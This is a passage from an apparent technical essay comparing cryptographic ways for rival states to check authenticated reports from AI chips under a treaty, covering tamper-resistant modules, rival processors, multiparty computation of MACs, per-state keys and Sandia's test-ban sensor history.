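An HSM with this generator could leak its keys without outputting one. It would also use the generator for routine messages, such as challenges to the smart cards, and someone who knew d and saw a challenge could compute keys that the module generated later.

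Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the generator, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported. NIST (2014) dropped it from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence. The evidence of intent is weaker than for Crypto AG, but the weakness is certainly exploitable. The network-equipment maker Juniper had built the generator into its NetScreen devices in 2008 with its own choice of Q, and an intruder later replaced that Q with another. Checkoway and colleagues also replaced the Q on a real device and decrypted a private network connection just by observing it. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* attributes the original swap, in 2012, to a group linked to the Chinese government, which would mean that a weakness the NSA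 may have planted became useful to a rival of the United States.

Juniper believed it was protected by a second generator that would scramble the output of the first, but a programming error kept the second generator from running in the default configuration.

### Spread the key over chips from different makers

One response is to assume that some components are malicious and design the module to stay secure anyway. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes an HSM of this kind, called Myst. It contains 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, and the chips in each group come from different manufacturers. Each chip generates its own random share of a private key, and no chip ever holds the whole key. Before revealing the public part of its share, each chip commits to it by sending out a hash, so no chip can choose its share after seeing the others in order to influence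 the resulting key. The key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is honest, even if nobody knows which one.

If each maker independently had a one-in-ten chance of being compromised, all three would be compromised one time in a thousand. Rival states could avoid relying on those odds by putting one chip from each of A, B and C in every group. Each state would then need to trust only its own chip.

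A Myst group takes 119 milliseconds to decrypt a message and about 517 to sign one. The full board can perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. Splitting the key among several chips makes decryption less than one per cent slower than using a single chip. At the decryption rate, nine boards could process 2,800 chip reports a second.

But Myst can't check MAC tags. Its private key is a sum, x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and decryption multiplies a point C from the encrypted message by x. Each chip can multiply C by its own share, and the three results add up to xC. HMAC and CMAC have no such property, as the previous section explained. The chips could hold paired seeds instead, but whatever combined their outputs would obtain the correct tag, and every AI chip would again need the custom firmware. The prototype also relies on the elliptic curve P-256, which a large quantum computer would break.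 Mavroudis and colleagues note that another curve could easily replace it, but the replacement would be equally vulnerable.

Two of Myst's design choices also suit a company better than a treaty. First, Myst assumes that the operator who selects the chips and the developer who supplies their software are both trustworthy. Rival states would instead each have to write the code for their own chip. Second, Myst needs all three chips in a group, so any one can halt the work. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this because a dead chip is easier to spot and replace than one that leaks. In verifying chip reports, however, a 28-hour halt could span an entire forbidden training run on 100,000 chips, and a kill switch in one maker's product would stop all 40 groups at once.

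### Make rival processors agree

If states cannot agree on a common design, Aarne and Petrie propose instead that two opposed blocs each make a security processor to the same specification. Both processors receive every input, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc, protect the processors and the circuit that compares them. Other countries can also trust the device, as long as they think the two blocs are not colluding. In Aarne and Petrie's example, security rises from 5 to 10 per cent of an AI chip's cost, but the increase would hardly matter for a handful of checking modules.

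This works with any MAC, since each processor computes the whole tag. If one processor accepts a forged report, the other's rejection exposes it. But the comparison does not stop a processor from leaking keys, and both processors hold every key. Mavroudis and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier designs that ran one computation on several chips, because replication catches errors without keeping secrets.

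A checking module's security therefore depends mainly on its enclosures. If A's processor contains a hidden transmitter, B's casing has to block the signal. The comparing circuit should sit inside the casings and release a verdict only when the processors agree and only at fixed times, so that a processor can't encode key bits in wrong answers or small delays. When the states replace the processors, they also have to destroy the old ones together, because A could otherwise recover the keys from its own.

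Lock-down also lets either bloc stop all checking by building a processor that gives one wrong answer at a convenient moment. With three rivals, the obvious remedy is to add a third processor and take a majority vote, as the Boeing 777's flight computers do. A single faulty or malicious processor then cannot block or change a verdict. But there are now three copies of the keys, and a leak from any one of them exposes the keys. In Myst, by contrast, adding chips makes the key harder to steal but the service easier to interrupt.

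### Let the other side choose the copy

Arms-control inspectors have long faced the problem of equipment that two rivals must both trust. The host state fears that an instrument will leak secrets, the inspecting state fears that it will give false readings, and each wants to be the last to examine it in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way round this:

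1. Both sides design the instrument together.
2. The host examines and approves several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under joint seal.
4. The inspectors take their copy apart in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the chosen instrument together and then use it.

The host has approved every copy, and it can't know which ones the inspectors will dismantle. Suppose A builds ten checking modules, and B and C pick one for use and four to take apart. If A has doctored one module, it has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in use. If A has doctored two, the chance that one is in use and the other escapes inspection is one in nine. Doctoring more than two lowers A's chance of success. This assumes that the laboratories would recognise a doctored module if they opened one.

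Kouzes and Fuller called random selection perhaps the most powerful tool, because ordinary testing cannot reveal a hidden feature that only a particular trigger activates. They also recommended using simple, older processors and rebuilding all the software from its source code to confirm that the installed version matches.

In their slides, MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the design conditions that both sides should impose, as part of a ban on components that either side can't fully understand, but an HSM that checks chips has to hold secret keys. The states could respect the purpose of the rule by making everything except the keys open to inspection and loading the keys only after they have chosen a module. After that, nobody could be allowed to examine the module in private. This counts against putting one in each capital, where its owner could examine it unobserved.

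Laboratory inspection might also miss some tampering. Mavroudis and colleagues cite malicious circuits that differ from the genuine version only in the chemical treatment of some transistors, and others that need a single extra logic gate. Comparing a module with its design won't reveal a flaw in the design itself. Dual_EC_DRBG was in a published standard, and a device that contained it would have matched its documentation. To address this, Aarne and Petrie would have rival experts justify every design choice to one another, including constants such as Q. MacArthur and colleagues conceded that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody yet understood its practical side well.

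The table applies the four tests to each arrangement, assuming that at most one state cheats.

| Arrangement | Each can check | None can forge | None can block or falsify | Outsider convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module on neutral ground, from one builder | Only if the builder is honest | Only if the builder is honest | No: the builder can falsify and the site's host can block | Only if it trusts the builder |
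| One module in each capital, from one builder | Only if the builder is honest | Only if each module also withstands its owner | Blocking fails, but stolen keys yield false verdicts | Only if it trusts the builder and every casing |
| Key split over three makers' chips, as in Myst | Not with existing MACs | Yes | No: any chip can halt the work | Yes, unless all three makers collude |
| Two rival processors that must match | Yes | Only if the enclosures stop leaks | No: either can force a lock-down | Yes, if it trusts the enclosures and the makers don't collude |
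| Three rival processors with a majority vote, at two sites | Yes | Only if the enclosures stop leaks | Yes | Yes, if it trusts the enclosures and no two makers collude |

Joint inspection and random selection would strengthen every row. Three processors with a majority vote come closest to passing all four tests, but they still keep every chip's key whole inside a machine that a rival helped to build. A single undetected leak would let a thief forge reports from all ten million chips.

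## Check the tag without assembling the key

Multiparty computation (MPC) can give the same accept-or-reject answer as a sealed box without assembling the key. Each state runs a server at home, built by people it trusts, that holds its pieces of the chip keys. To check a report, the servers exchange messages that look random to their recipients, and the states learn only the joint verdict. The correct tag never appears on any server, so a state can't collect it by submitting a false report, as it could with the paired seeds.

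MPC breaks the scrambling in HMAC and CMAC into thousands of tiny steps, each simple enough for the states to carry out on shares.

### One gate at a time

Engineers can build any fixed computation from two operations on bits: XOR, which the paired seeds also used, and AND, which gives 1 only when both bits are 1.

In *Symphony*, Morita, Pohle and colleagues (2026) split a secret bit x into three random bits so that x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃. Of three states, A holds x₁ and x₂, B holds x₂ and x₃, and C holds x₃ and x₁. Each state lacks one piece and so learns nothing about x, but any two together have all three.

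For an XOR gate, each state XORs the pieces it already holds and sends no messages. An AND gate takes more work. Multiplying out (x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃)(y₁ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ y₃) gives nine products, and for each of them some state holds both factors:

- A computes x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁.
- B computes x₂y₂ ⊕ x₂y₃ ⊕ x₃y₂.
- C computes x₃y₃ ⊕ x₃y₁ ⊕ x₁y₃.

If x = 1 is split into pieces 1, 1 and 1, and y = 1 into pieces 0, 1 and 0, then A computes 1, B computes 0 and C computes 0. These results XOR to 1, which equals x AND y. The three results are the pieces of that answer, but each state needs a second piece to restore the layout, so A sends its result to C, B to A, and C to B.

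An unmasked result could reveal information about the sender's other pieces, so each state first XORs its result with a random mask. Each pair of states derives a random bit from a key they share, such as r_AB for A and B. A's mask is r_AB ⊕ r_AC, B's is r_AB ⊕ r_BC and C's is r_AC ⊕ r_BC. Each random bit appears in two masks, so the masks cancel when the masked results are XORed together. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow and Carle, 2022) also derives masks from pairwise shared keys.

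Each state sends one bit per AND gate and nothing for an XOR gate. The time and communication needed to check a tag depend mainly on how many AND gates the MAC contains and how many of them have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

### From a chip report to a verdict

Symphony is one entry in a NIST effort to collect methods for running standard cryptography on split keys. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets the rules, which include a category for MACs. Entries in that category generate a tag from a split key, but checking a chip report also requires a comparison that keeps the correct tag hidden. The procedure below adds this comparison to Symphony's version of CMAC. It is an adaptation for chip reports, not a published design.

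Suppose that the chip hashes its report m and tags the resulting digest, and that the states hold its key K in pieces.

1. Each state computes the digest h = SHA-256(m) on its own computer. The digest is 256 bits long and fills two AES blocks, h₁ and h₂. The states confirm that they all have the same report and the same claimed tag t′.
2. The servers encrypt h₁ under the shared key. AES repeats four operations, and three of them only XOR bits or move them around, which each server can do alone. The fourth, the S-box, replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. It takes AND gates, and therefore messages.
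3. The servers XOR the result with h₂ and with a constant that CMAC derives from K, then encrypt again. Each now holds pieces of the correct tag t.
4. They XOR t′ into those pieces to get pieces of the difference d = t ⊕ t′, which is zero only if the claimed tag is right.
5. They multiply d by a random 128-bit number r that exists only in pieces.
6. They verify that everyone has followed the rules, then reveal the product r·d. If it is zero they accept the report, and otherwise they reject it.

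Hashing the report outside the protocol reveals nothing secret, because every state can already read the report. But the digest must keep its full length. Otherwise, a host state could look for two reports with the same digest, have the chip tag the harmless one, and attach that tag to the other. With a 256-bit digest, the search would take about 2^128 attempts. Cutting the digest to a single 128-bit AES block would reduce that to about 2^64, which a national agency could manage.

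NIST's effort is at an early stage. According to NIST, teams had presented 60 proposals in three rounds of previews by mid-October 2026, but only three covered its standard symmetric methods. It had not yet set deadlines for full submissions. In January, Morita and colleagues had working code for AES but were still writing the code for MACs. Estimates of how fast states could check tags therefore have to start from the speed of AES.

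### How many gates a MAC contains

AES puts each 16-byte block through 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Every round sends 16 bytes through the S-box, and *MAESTRO* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimised S-box circuit with 32 AND gates. Each block therefore needs 5,120 AND gates with a 128-bit key and 7,168 with a 256-bit key, which is the better choice if the key has to withstand quantum computers.

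SHA-256 needs more AND gates because it adds 32-bit numbers, and each carry from one column to the next takes an AND gate. Processing a 64-byte block requires 600 additions of 31 gates each, plus 4,096 gates for two functions that choose between bits, for a total of about 22,700. Each carry also depends on the one before it, so a hash needs many more rounds of messages than a cipher does.

The table applies these counts to the 200-byte report from the previous section. It assumes the states have already computed everything that depends only on the key and kept the results in pieces.

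| What the chip computes | Blocks inside the protocol | AND gates per check |
|---|---|---|
| CMAC with AES-256, over the digest | 2 | 14,336 |
| CMAC with AES-256, over the whole report | 13 | 93,184 |
| HMAC with SHA-256, over the digest | 2 | about 45,400 |
| HMAC with SHA-256, over the whole report | 5 | about 113,500 |

HMAC mixes the key into the first block it hashes, so everything after that depends on a secret, and the states must process even a public report inside the protocol. They can avoid most of this work only if the chip tags a digest of the report instead. A chip that already tags whole reports would need new firmware to do this.

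### Keeping up with ten million chips

Each check takes two AES blocks, so 2,800 checks a second require 5,600 blocks a second. The table gives measured AES-128 speeds and the number of checks a second each would allow. The first two rows come from Harth-Kitzerow and Carle, and the rest from MAESTRO.

| Parties | Cheating parties withstood | Network | AES blocks a second | Checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
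| 3 | None | Local, 25 Gbit/s | 5.1 to 6.0 million | 2.6 to 3.0 million |
| 4 | One | Local, 25 Gbit/s | 3.6 million | 1.8 million |
| 3 | None | Local, 10 Gbit/s | 730,000 | 365,000 |
| 3 | One | Local, 10 Gbit/s | 49,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | None | 50 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip | 11,600 | 5,800 |
| 3 | One | 50 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip | 6,100 | 3,000 |

Protocols that can't withstand cheating still hide the key from a party that follows the rules but tries to learn the key from what it sees. That isn't enough for rival governments, so the relevant rows are those with one cheating party.

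The test in the last row most closely resembles three servers in three distant capitals, and its speed is just about sufficient. At 3,000 checks a second, the states would finish an hour's reports in 55 minutes. AES-256 has 1.4 times as many rounds as AES-128, which would cut the rate to about 2,200 and require a second set of servers. If the chips tagged whole reports with CMAC, the states would need nine sets. These requirements are modest, because the test connection was slow. In the protocol behind the last row, each server sends 3,200 bits per block, so the whole fleet would use about 18 megabits a second with AES-128.

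Protection against cheating used to be much slower over long distances. On the same 100-millisecond connection, an older method processed 743 blocks a second. It required the parties to prepare extra multiplications and use up some of them as tests. Morita and colleagues instead combine all the multiplications in a batch into one check, whose messages grow very slowly with the size of the batch. The chance that cheating goes undetected is at most about one in 137 billion. The check takes a lot of computation on each party's own machines, so it slows the work fifteenfold on a fast local network but only twofold on a slow intercontinental one.

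Harth-Kitzerow and Carle's results, the fastest, came from processing more than 90 million blocks at once, or over four hours' worth of reports from the whole fleet. A treaty that required hourly verdicts would have smaller batches, though it would also need less than a five-hundredth of that speed.

Distance delays each verdict only slightly. An AES-256 block takes 42 rounds of messages in MAESTRO's design, so two blocks take 84. If each message needs 50 milliseconds to arrive, the total delay is about four seconds. *Trifecta*, another three-party protocol, computes AES in under a second over a real wide-area network. The faster speed might matter for a location check but hardly matters for an hourly report.

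Putting all the servers in one data centre would let them communicate faster. De Viti, Sheff and colleagues (2022) do this in *CoVault* to analyse personal data. They recognise that parties in the same building are easier to attack together, by technical, political or physical means, so they isolate each party in a protected area of a processor from a different manufacturer, Intel and AMD in their prototype. Rival states could hardly regard two American companies as independent of each other, and one state would host the building. Intercontinental connections are fast enough that the states have little reason to take the risk of sharing a data centre.

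### A tag that needs almost no messages

The one-time tag t = am + b suits MPC much better than CMAC does, because each state can compute its share of the tag without contacting anyone.

Suppose two states hold shares that add up to the key, modulo 101 as before. The chip's key is a = 17 and b = 40. The first state holds 60 and 90, the second 58 and 51. For the report m = 5:

- The chip computes 17 × 5 + 40 = 125, which leaves 24. That is the tag.
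- The first state computes 60 × 5 + 90 = 390, which leaves 87.
- The second state computes 58 × 5 + 51 = 341, which leaves 38.
- The two results add up to 125, which again leaves 24.

As in the earlier version of this scheme, two tags made with the same b would reveal a, even to an eavesdropper who holds no shares. So the chip can keep the same a but needs a new b for every report, and storing all the b values takes up secret memory.

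GMAC, a standard MAC that Symphony also covers, avoids the storage by computing each b with AES. It splits the report into 128-bit blocks m₁ to mₙ, the last of which records the length, and computes

t = m₁Hⁿ ⊕ m₂Hⁿ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ mₙH ⊕ AES(K, N)

H is a secret number that depends only on K, and N is a number the chip never uses twice. Multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit strings, and addition is XOR. The states can compute the powers of H once for each chip and store them in pieces. A 200-byte report needs 14 powers, which take about 4.5 gigabytes per state for all ten million chips. Every term except the last is then a public block times a stored power of H, so each server can compute its piece of those terms alone.

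A GMAC check therefore needs just one AES block inside the protocol, however long the report is. With AES-256 and one cheating party, the intercontinental speed in the table would allow about 4,300 checks a second, enough for the whole fleet on a single set of servers. The chip also doesn't have to hash its reports first. But if a chip ever repeats N, the two tags can reveal H, which would let an outsider forge reports. The running number in each report could serve as N, as long as a power cut or a deliberate reset can't set it back.

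### Reveal that a tag is wrong, but not by how much

To finish a check, the two states in the example must compare their result with the tag on the report. Suppose someone submits m = 5 with a false tag of 30. If the states revealed the difference, 24 − 30 ≡ 95 (mod 101), anyone could add it to 30 and recover the correct tag, 24.

The states prevent this by multiplying the difference by a random number r that neither of them knows. If r is 44, the product is 95 × 44 = 4,180, which leaves 39 when divided by 101. The states learn only that the tag is wrong, because every non-zero difference would give 39 for exactly one value of r. If the tag is right, the difference is zero and so is the product, whatever r is. In the toy example, r is zero one time in 101, and the states would then accept a forgery. With 128-bit numbers, the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

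Multiplying shared numbers is harder for two states than for three, because neither state may hold both factors of a product. The two states can use random numbers u and v and their product w, all prepared in advance and split into shares. For example, if u = 20 and v = 33, then w = 660, which leaves a remainder of 54 when divided by 101.

1. The states reveal d − u = 95 − 20 = 75 and r − v = 44 − 33 = 11. These give nothing away, because u and v are random and secret.
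2. The product r·d equals w + 75v + 11u + 75 × 11. Each state works out its share of this from its shares of w, v and u, and one of them adds the constant.
3. They add their results and get 54 + 2,475 + 220 + 825 = 3,574, which leaves 39.

Someone has to produce u, v and w without either state learning all three, and they are good for only one multiplication.

A state can also lie about its share when the states reveal a number. SPDZ, a widely used family of MPC protocols that dates from 2012, guards against this with linear MACs of its own. The parties hold shares of a secret number α and, for each shared value x, shares of the tag αx. SPDZ can leave out the b because the parties never reveal these tags.

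Say α is 10, split into shares of 70 and 41, and x is the value 24 from before, in shares of 87 and 38. The tag αx is 240, which is 38 modulo 101, in shares of 50 and 89. If the second state announces its share of x as 40 instead of 38, x comes out as 26. Each state then subtracts 26 times its share of α from its share of the tag. The first gets 48 and the second gets 33. These add up to 81 instead of zero, which exposes the lie. To hide it, the second state would have had to add 2α to its share of the tag, and it doesn't know α.

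But the failed check has revealed α. The second state knows it added 2, so it can tell that 81 is −2α and solve for α = 10. This is acceptable in SPDZ because the protocol stops after a failed check and the parties discard α. A chip's key has to remain usable after failed checks, since anyone can send in a report with a bad tag, so checking a chip report requires the random multiplier.

Morita and colleagues faced a similar problem in the version of MAESTRO that looks up whole bytes in a table. Standard ways of verifying the multiplications let a cheater learn the size of an error. In that version, the size depends on secret data, so they changed the verification to reveal only whether an error occurred.

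### Three states need less than two

Three states can do all this without public-key cryptography if at most one of them cheats, a condition cryptographers call an honest majority. *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* describes protocols whose secrecy rests on counting arguments like Shamir's, including some that withstand cheating. Practical versions such as Symphony also use ciphers and hash functions to send fewer messages.

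The states also need private connections between their servers. Symphony can build these from secret keys that each pair of parties already shares. Three states form only three pairs, so couriers could deliver the keys on disks. The states could then keep checking reports even if every public-key method failed.

The reason lies in the nine products of the AND gate. With three states, at least one state holds both factors of each product. If only A and B take part, they split each bit in two, so that x = x_A ⊕ x_B and y = y_A ⊕ y_B. To compute x AND y, they need x_A·y_B, but only A knows x_A and only B knows y_B.

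A and B can split the product x_A·y_B between them by oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver picked, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. A chooses a random bit s and offers s and s ⊕ x_A. B takes the first message if y_B is 0 and the second if it is 1. B gets s ⊕ x_A·y_B and A keeps s, so each holds one XOR share of the product.

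Nobody knows how to build oblivious transfer from an ordinary cipher or hash function alone, and theoretical results rule out the usual ways of trying. It normally takes public-key cryptography, though not much of it. In Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), *MiniMPC*, another entry in NIST's effort, the parties begin with a small number of oblivious transfers and stretch them into as many as they need with symmetric methods. Cui and colleagues leave the source of the first few open:

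- The states could use the Diffie–Hellman method, but a large quantum computer would break it.
- They could use learning with errors, a lattice problem that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers.
- They could get the transfers from a trusted third party, which must not collude with either state.

Lattices undercut the case for MPC, even though they look like the obvious choice. The signature standard ML-DSA rests on a closely related lattice problem. If the states trust lattices enough to protect their MPC, the chip could sign its reports with ML-DSA, and everyone could check them without any joint computation. Hash-based signatures assume even less. Two-state MPC therefore offers no advantage over signatures as insurance against the failure of public-key methods.

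This approach makes sense only for existing chips that have only old signing circuits, since the states could at least update their own servers when a public-key method fails, though they would have to act in time. If B records its traffic with A and the method behind their first oblivious transfers breaks a year later, B may be able to recover A's shares, and with them every key the chips still use.

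MiniMPC also works with more than two parties and protects the key even if all but one of them conspire. This addresses a serious weakness of the three-state layout, in which A and B can secretly pool their pieces and assemble every key. Under MiniMPC, A and B could not forge a report without C, but nobody could get a verdict without C either.

### When a state stops or lies

Symphony and MiniMPC offer security with abort. If a party cheats or stops answering, the others stop too, and nobody gets a verdict. NIST's rules allow this where availability isn't critical, but it is critical for chip reports. If C is doing a forbidden training run, it can unplug its server for 28 hours to block the verdicts.

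The states can at least keep C from choosing which verdicts to block. In the three-state layout, two states hold each piece of the final product. If the states finish verifying a batch before they reveal anything, A and B can supply each other's missing pieces even if C then stops responding. So C has to decide before it knows the result whether to stop. If the batch contains an hour's reports, C can't block the one that incriminates it without also blocking ten million others, which everyone would notice.

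A and B could also carry on without C, because between them they hold every piece of every key. They would have to switch to a two-party protocol, which needs oblivious transfers and so seems to bring back public-key cryptography. Combining Symphony's approach with MiniMPC's may avoid this, though nobody appears to have published the combination. While all three states still cooperate, they could use their three-party protocol to make a small stock of oblivious transfers for each pair. If one state later dropped out, the other two could extend their stock using only symmetric methods.

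It isn't always clear which state to leave out. A failed verification shows that somebody cheated but not who, and a server that doesn't respond may only have lost its connection. The simplest solution is to let all three pairs try, since at least one pair consists of two honest states.

This fallback would be much more demanding than the normal procedure. Two-party protocols such as MiniMPC use garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts the whole circuit and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. They need few rounds of messages but a lot of data. Even a three-party version, which needs less data, takes about 614,400 bits for an AES-128 block. For 2,800 GMAC checks a second with AES-256, that comes to 2.4 gigabits a second, and a two-party version that withstands cheating would need more. Governments could afford such a connection, but Cui and colleagues have not yet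 reported any speeds.

CoVault's prototype avoids most of the overhead of protecting against cheats by running a simpler two-party protocol twice, with the roles reversed, and comparing the results. A cheater can learn one bit of secret information each time. De Viti and colleagues accept this leak for statistics on personal data, but repeated leaks would be more dangerous for a chip key that stays in use for years. A cheater would often expose itself, since a wrong guess about the secret makes the two results differ. But if the states dismissed such mismatches as technical faults and continued, 256 leaked bits could add up to a whole key.

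MPC also can't make a state enter its real shares. A false share won't get a forged report accepted, because the state would have to guess the tag that the altered key produces. But it can make a genuine report fail, which a state would want if its own chip's report incriminated it. With three states, another state holds a copy of every piece, so the verification detects the change and the check ends without a verdict. With two states, there is no second copy of the altered piece, so the result would look like an ordinary rejection.

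CoVault detects false shares by attaching a MAC to each piece of data before splitting it, then checking that MAC inside the computation. De Viti and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation and avoid it where they can. For chip keys, checking a linear tag like SPDZ's would need only a few multiplications. Whoever first divides the keys would have to attach the tags. A state that lied about its shares could then still stop a check, but it couldn't make a genuine report look forged.

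## Give each state its own key

Paired seeds, shared modules and MPC all protect a secret that several states depend on. A chip could instead share a different key with each state and send each state a tag made with that state's key. No state would then hold a key that could forge another's tags, and none would need help to check a report.

### Three keys, three tags

1. At set-up, the chip receives three independent keys, K_A, K_B and K_C. Each state gets a copy of its own key and no other.
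2. For a report m, the chip computes t_A = F(K_A, m), t_B = F(K_B, m) and t_C = F(K_C, m), where F is the MAC function.
3. The chip sends every state the report with all three tags. At 16 bytes each, the tags take up 48 bytes.
4. Each state checks its own tag with its own key.

Each state does as little work as a single checker holding all the keys. Each state can also cut its key storage from 320 megabytes to 32 bytes by deriving each chip's key from a master key and the chip's number. A chip already built for a single key would need new firmware and storage for two more keys.

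The scheme easily passes the first two tests. Each state checks reports alone. A can forge a report that A would accept, but no other state would accept it. Even B and C together can't forge a report that A would accept, because neither has K_A. This is better than paired seeds or three-state MPC, where any two states can forge reports that the third would accept.

Once a report has arrived intact, no state can block or falsify another's verdict, so the scheme also passes the third test, except that the host state can damage a tag in transit. It fails the fourth test, convincing an outsider, because A could have computed t_A itself.

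### Sandia's test-ban sensors

Arms-control engineers worked through the same problem in the early 1970s, when Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. As Simmons recounts in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Soviets had to be able to read everything the stations sent, because otherwise the United States could have used the stations to send other information. The Americans had to be sure the Soviets could not forge the data.

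In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues settled on what cryptographers now call a message authentication code (MAC), with the United States holding the key. The Soviets could read the seismic data at once, but they couldn't tell whether a tag was genuine or a hidden message. The United States would therefore hand over each key once the station had stopped using it, and the Soviets would recompute the old tags to check them. Changing keys often could cut the wait for this check to about the delay of a two-way satellite link.

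AI chips would raise the same worry on a larger scale. C can't read the tags its chips send to A and B. If someone had doctored the chips to send stolen data in place of the tags, a cluster of 100,000 chips could leak 3.2 megabytes an hour, or about 28 gigabytes a year.

The 1972 design left the United States able to forge data, so the Soviets could dismiss incriminating data as American disinformation. Simmons points out that this matters if a state wants to persuade the United Nations or NATO, but not if it only wants to act alone, as the United States did when it resumed atmospheric testing in 1962 after the Soviets had broken a moratorium.

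Public-key cryptography, which was published a few years later, didn't solve this by itself. The Soviets could now check every message immediately, but the United States would install the sensor and know its private key. Sandia then considered an early form of split custody, in which the host, the monitoring state and an arbiter would each contribute to one private key, for example by XORing three keys, so that none of them would know the result. According to Simmons, the logic was sound, but Sandia dropped the idea because the equipment was hard to trust in practice.

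Sandia chose a chain of devices. Each party builds its own device, gives it a private key that nobody else knows, and shares the matching public key with everyone.

1. The first device encrypts the seismic data, along with the station number, date and message number, under its private key. Anyone can decrypt the result with the public key, so this works as a signature and hides nothing.
2. The second device encrypts the output of the first, and the third encrypts the output of the second.
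3. Anyone with the three public keys can undo the layers and look for the expected station number and date.

An arbiter can run this check itself and only has to believe that the parties did not all conspire. A party can't disown an old message by publishing its own private key, because the other layers remain secure. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, calls this a complete technical solution, in which each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed".

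That guarantee depends on public keys. Three MAC tags are as independent of one another as Sandia's three devices, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge it. Sandia later recommended public keys for monitoring by many countries together, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

### A good tag for A and a bad one for B

Suppose one of C's chips reports a forbidden training run. C can't forge a tag for a different report, but it can flip one bit of t_B before passing on the real report. A then sees a valid report and B sees an invalid one. C can claim that A made the report up, and B has some reason to believe it. B can also cause this dispute alone by claiming that a valid tag is invalid.

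Computer scientists ran into this problem when they built services that keep working even if some of their servers send false messages. The servers, called replicas, must process clients' requests in the same order. Clients used to sign each request. In *Authenticated Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Public-Key Cryptography*, Castro and Liskov (1999) replaced most of the signatures with lists of MACs, each list containing one MAC per replica. On a 200-megahertz computer, an RSA signature took 43 milliseconds to make and a MAC took about 10 microseconds.

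Castro and Liskov recognised that if one replica accepts a signed message, the others will too, whereas one correct MAC doesn't show that the rest of the list is correct. They described three ways a dishonest client could exploit partly wrong lists, and designed a defence against each. Two of the defences eventually require signatures from the client.

A decade later, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) tested the attack in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*. A single client sent requests with a correct MAC for the lead replica and wrong ones for the others. Castro and Liskov's system fell from 61,710 requests a second to none, and a newer system, Zyzzyva, fell from 65,999 to none. Both designs should in theory have recovered, so the failures were partly due to unfinished software. Clement and colleagues suggest that programmers got the recovery steps wrong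 or overlooked them because they were complicated. Their own system went back to signed requests and handled 38,667 a second with or without the attacker.

A can keep checking reports whatever B thinks of them, so a treaty would not stop working in the same way. The damage would be political, because if sanctions require A and B to agree, C can prevent agreement by damaging one tag per report.

In Castro and Liskov's design, clients add one more MAC that covers the whole list, so the lead replica can tell if anyone has tampered with it. An AI chip could do the same for every state by computing a second tag for each, covering the report and all three original tags. The six tags take up 96 bytes. If A's second tag is correct, A knows that t_B and t_C are exactly as the chip made them, and it can safely forward the report to B and C. If C has damaged t_B in every copy, A's second tag fails as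 well. C can therefore deliver only a report that everyone can verify or one that nobody fully accepts, and the states can agree to treat the second kind as missing. This assumes that C has not taken over the chip.

### Open the keys after the hour

The second tags do nothing about B lying. A possible remedy adapts Sandia's 1972 practice of releasing used keys to chip reports, but this adaptation is not a published protocol.

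The chip uses a new key for each state every hour. Each state's keys form a chain in which each hour's key is the hash of the next hour's, so anyone who has an early key can recognise a later one by hashing it repeatedly until it matches the early one, but can't predict it. At set-up, all three states record the first value of each chain. They log all the reports for a given hour before any of them reveals a key for that hour.

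If B then claims that t_B was wrong, the others ask it to reveal the key. They check that the key's hash matches the recorded value, then recompute the tag to see whether B was lying. B can refuse, but the refusal is public. Revealing the keys also lets C confirm that the tags its chips sent to A and B contained no hidden messages.

An outsider can also use the tags as evidence if it receives the log, or a hash of it, before any state opens its key. If all three states then open their keys and all the tags are correct, either the chip sent the report or all three states conspired to forge it. Simmons needed public keys for that guarantee. If A and B try to frame C with a false report, they can't produce a correct t_C, and C can clear itself by opening its key. A guilty C would have to refuse to open its key, which would look bad but is weaker evidence than a tag that anyone can check. All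 of this also depends on the values recorded at set-up, and therefore on whoever installed the keys.

### One tag that every state can check

Separate tags add up when there are many states. In *Multi-receiver/multi-sender network security* (1992), Desmedt, Frankel and Yung showed how a sender can publish one tag that each receiver checks with a different secret. Their method uses lines or curves, as Shamir's secret sharing does, and an unlimited amount of computing power doesn't help a forger. Here is the version that withstands one dishonest receiver, with all arithmetic modulo 101:

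1. The chip holds two random lines, P0(x) = 3 + 2x and P1(x) = 5 + 7x.
2. State 1 gets the heights of both lines at x = 1, which are 5 and 12. State 2 gets the heights at x = 2, which are 7 and 19. State 3 gets the heights at x = 3, which are 9 and 26.
3. To authenticate the message 4, the chip adds 4 times the second line to the first and publishes the result, 23 + 30x.
4. State 2 computes 7 + 4 × 19 = 83 from its own numbers. The published line gives 23 + 30 × 2 = 83 as well, so state 2 accepts.

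State 1 does the same at x = 1 and gets 53 both ways. State 3 gets 113, which leaves 12.

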